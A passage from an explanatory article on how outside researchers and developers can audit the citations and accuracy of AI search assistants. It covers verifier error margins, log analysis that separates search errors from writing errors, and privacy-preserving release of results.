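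Those numbers apply only if the verifier is perfect. With HallOumi's error rates, the margin would grow from 3 to about 6.6 points, and uncertainty in those rates would widen it further. Auditors can also calculate the margin directly from the data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this by repeatedly drawing whole papers at random, rather than individual comparisons within them, and auditors could do the same with whole answers.

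### What outsiders can measure

Outsiders can do all the checks above by saving answers and cited pages, repeating questions and comparing assistants. But the work is slow and covers only some users. Xu and colleagues searched from one location in the United States with a fresh browser each time, so their results may not apply to someone with a Google account and a long search history. They want companies to give independent researchers direct access designed for audits.

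Outsiders find it much harder to learn why an answer went wrong. Xu and colleagues suspect that AI Overviews took weather figures from Google's own data feeds rather than the cited pages, but only Google can confirm this. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that ChatGPT's answers varied even when it reported the same search query and cited the same sites. They could not tell whether the cause was the search, the writing or an experiment by OpenAI.

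A developer could check the logs to see which passages the model received before it wrote each sentence. This would separate search errors, where the model never received the right passage, from writing errors, where it received the passage but left out the seven-day limit. The developer could also look for citations that the system added only after finishing the answer.

Developers know what people ask and how often they open each kind of link. They could randomly show some users a link to the relevant passage and others a quotation, then compare how many opened the source. But a click does not prove that someone read the page, and logs rarely record what users did after leaving, such as whether they took the right dose of a medicine. To learn that, researchers would have to ask users what they understood and what they did next.

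Logs contain private questions about health, money and relationships, so developers cannot simply publish them. They could run an outside auditor's software on the logs and release only the totals. They should also publish the questions' topics, the definition of support and the results of the human checks, because otherwise a developer could choose the most flattering method.
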